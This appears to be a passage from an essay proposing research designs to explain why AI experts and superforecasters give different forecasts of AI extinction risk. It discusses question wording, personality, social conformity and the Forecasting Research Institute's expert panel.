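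The wording of the first question could create a difference in starting points. College graduates gave far lower estimates of AI risk when they first saw the odds of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues suggest that such examples probably wouldn't lower AI researchers' estimates as much, because researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. If so, the examples would widen the gap between experts and non-experts without changing what anyone believes about AI. To measure this effect, investigators should randomly assign the wording within each of the four groups.

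Nobody will know what happens by 2100 in time to score these forecasts. The short-run questions show how accurate people are about the next few years, and researchers can also score people on how well they predict others' long-run forecasts. A post on the blog Telling the Future, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, explains that such scores identify good forecasters almost as well as real outcomes do. These scores help measure skill, but they can't show whether the group's view of extinction is right.

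### Personality and company

Some possible causes don't fit neatly into the table. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides' trust in different kinds of argument may come from a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives, but they have not tested any of these. They noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more of their emails, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

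Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who had kept up a demanding hobby for years, so we would expect them to meet deadlines whether or not conscientious people worry less about AI. A personality questionnaire in the four-group study would show whether the more conscientious people within each group give lower forecasts. If they don't, conscientiousness can't easily explain the gap between the groups.

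Personality would need to have a very strong effect to explain the whole gap. If AI experts scored half a standard deviation higher on openness than superforecasters, each full standard deviation would have to multiply a person's odds by 64 to produce an eightfold difference in odds. If each standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.5, openness would explain only a 1.22-fold difference.

Social influence could lead people to adopt their colleagues' views because they want to fit in, or because they take those views as a sign that good evidence exists. Whether people like themselves would change their minds was one of the more informative questions for both sides in the collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely to explain this, and they hope to separate the two in future work.

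The four-group study could do so with two more random assignments. In the first, half of the participants would be told that colleagues will see their names beside their forecasts, and the rest would answer anonymously. If AI experts gave higher estimates in public and superforecasters gave lower ones, the wish to fit in would be a good explanation for part of the gap. In the second, all participants would learn that some of their peers had changed their forecasts, but only half would read the reasons. If participants who didn't read the reasons changed their own forecasts just as much, they would be either trusting their peers' judgment or following the group. Comparing the public and anonymous answers would help distinguish these two explanations.

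### Plans already published

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is the closest existing project to this design. The institute plans to identify the most accurate people among its experts, its superforecasters and the public, which would produce something like the four groups. It will repeat many questions to see how people update, tell forecasters how accurate they have been, and check whether that feedback improves their later forecasts. It also plans to vary the wording and order of questions, and to look for "schools of thought", or clusters of people who answer many questions similarly. Questions that resolve in 2027 and 2030 will allow a more precise test of whether accurate people have different long-run beliefs.

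*Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy. Their predictions could be compared with the modules' actual effects, but the survey's description doesn't mention beliefs about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues have proposed repeating their collaboration on another subject that divides people as sharply as AI does.

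The panel's published plans don't include a lottery for courses or controlled evidence about AI risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute could add both. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If all the experts took the proficiency test and a fifth did as well as superforecasters, the study could compare about 68 good forecasters with some 270 other experts. Under the earlier assumptions, that comparison could detect a difference in sensitivity of 0.19. Comparing those 68 experts with the 60 superforecasters could detect a difference of about 0.25.
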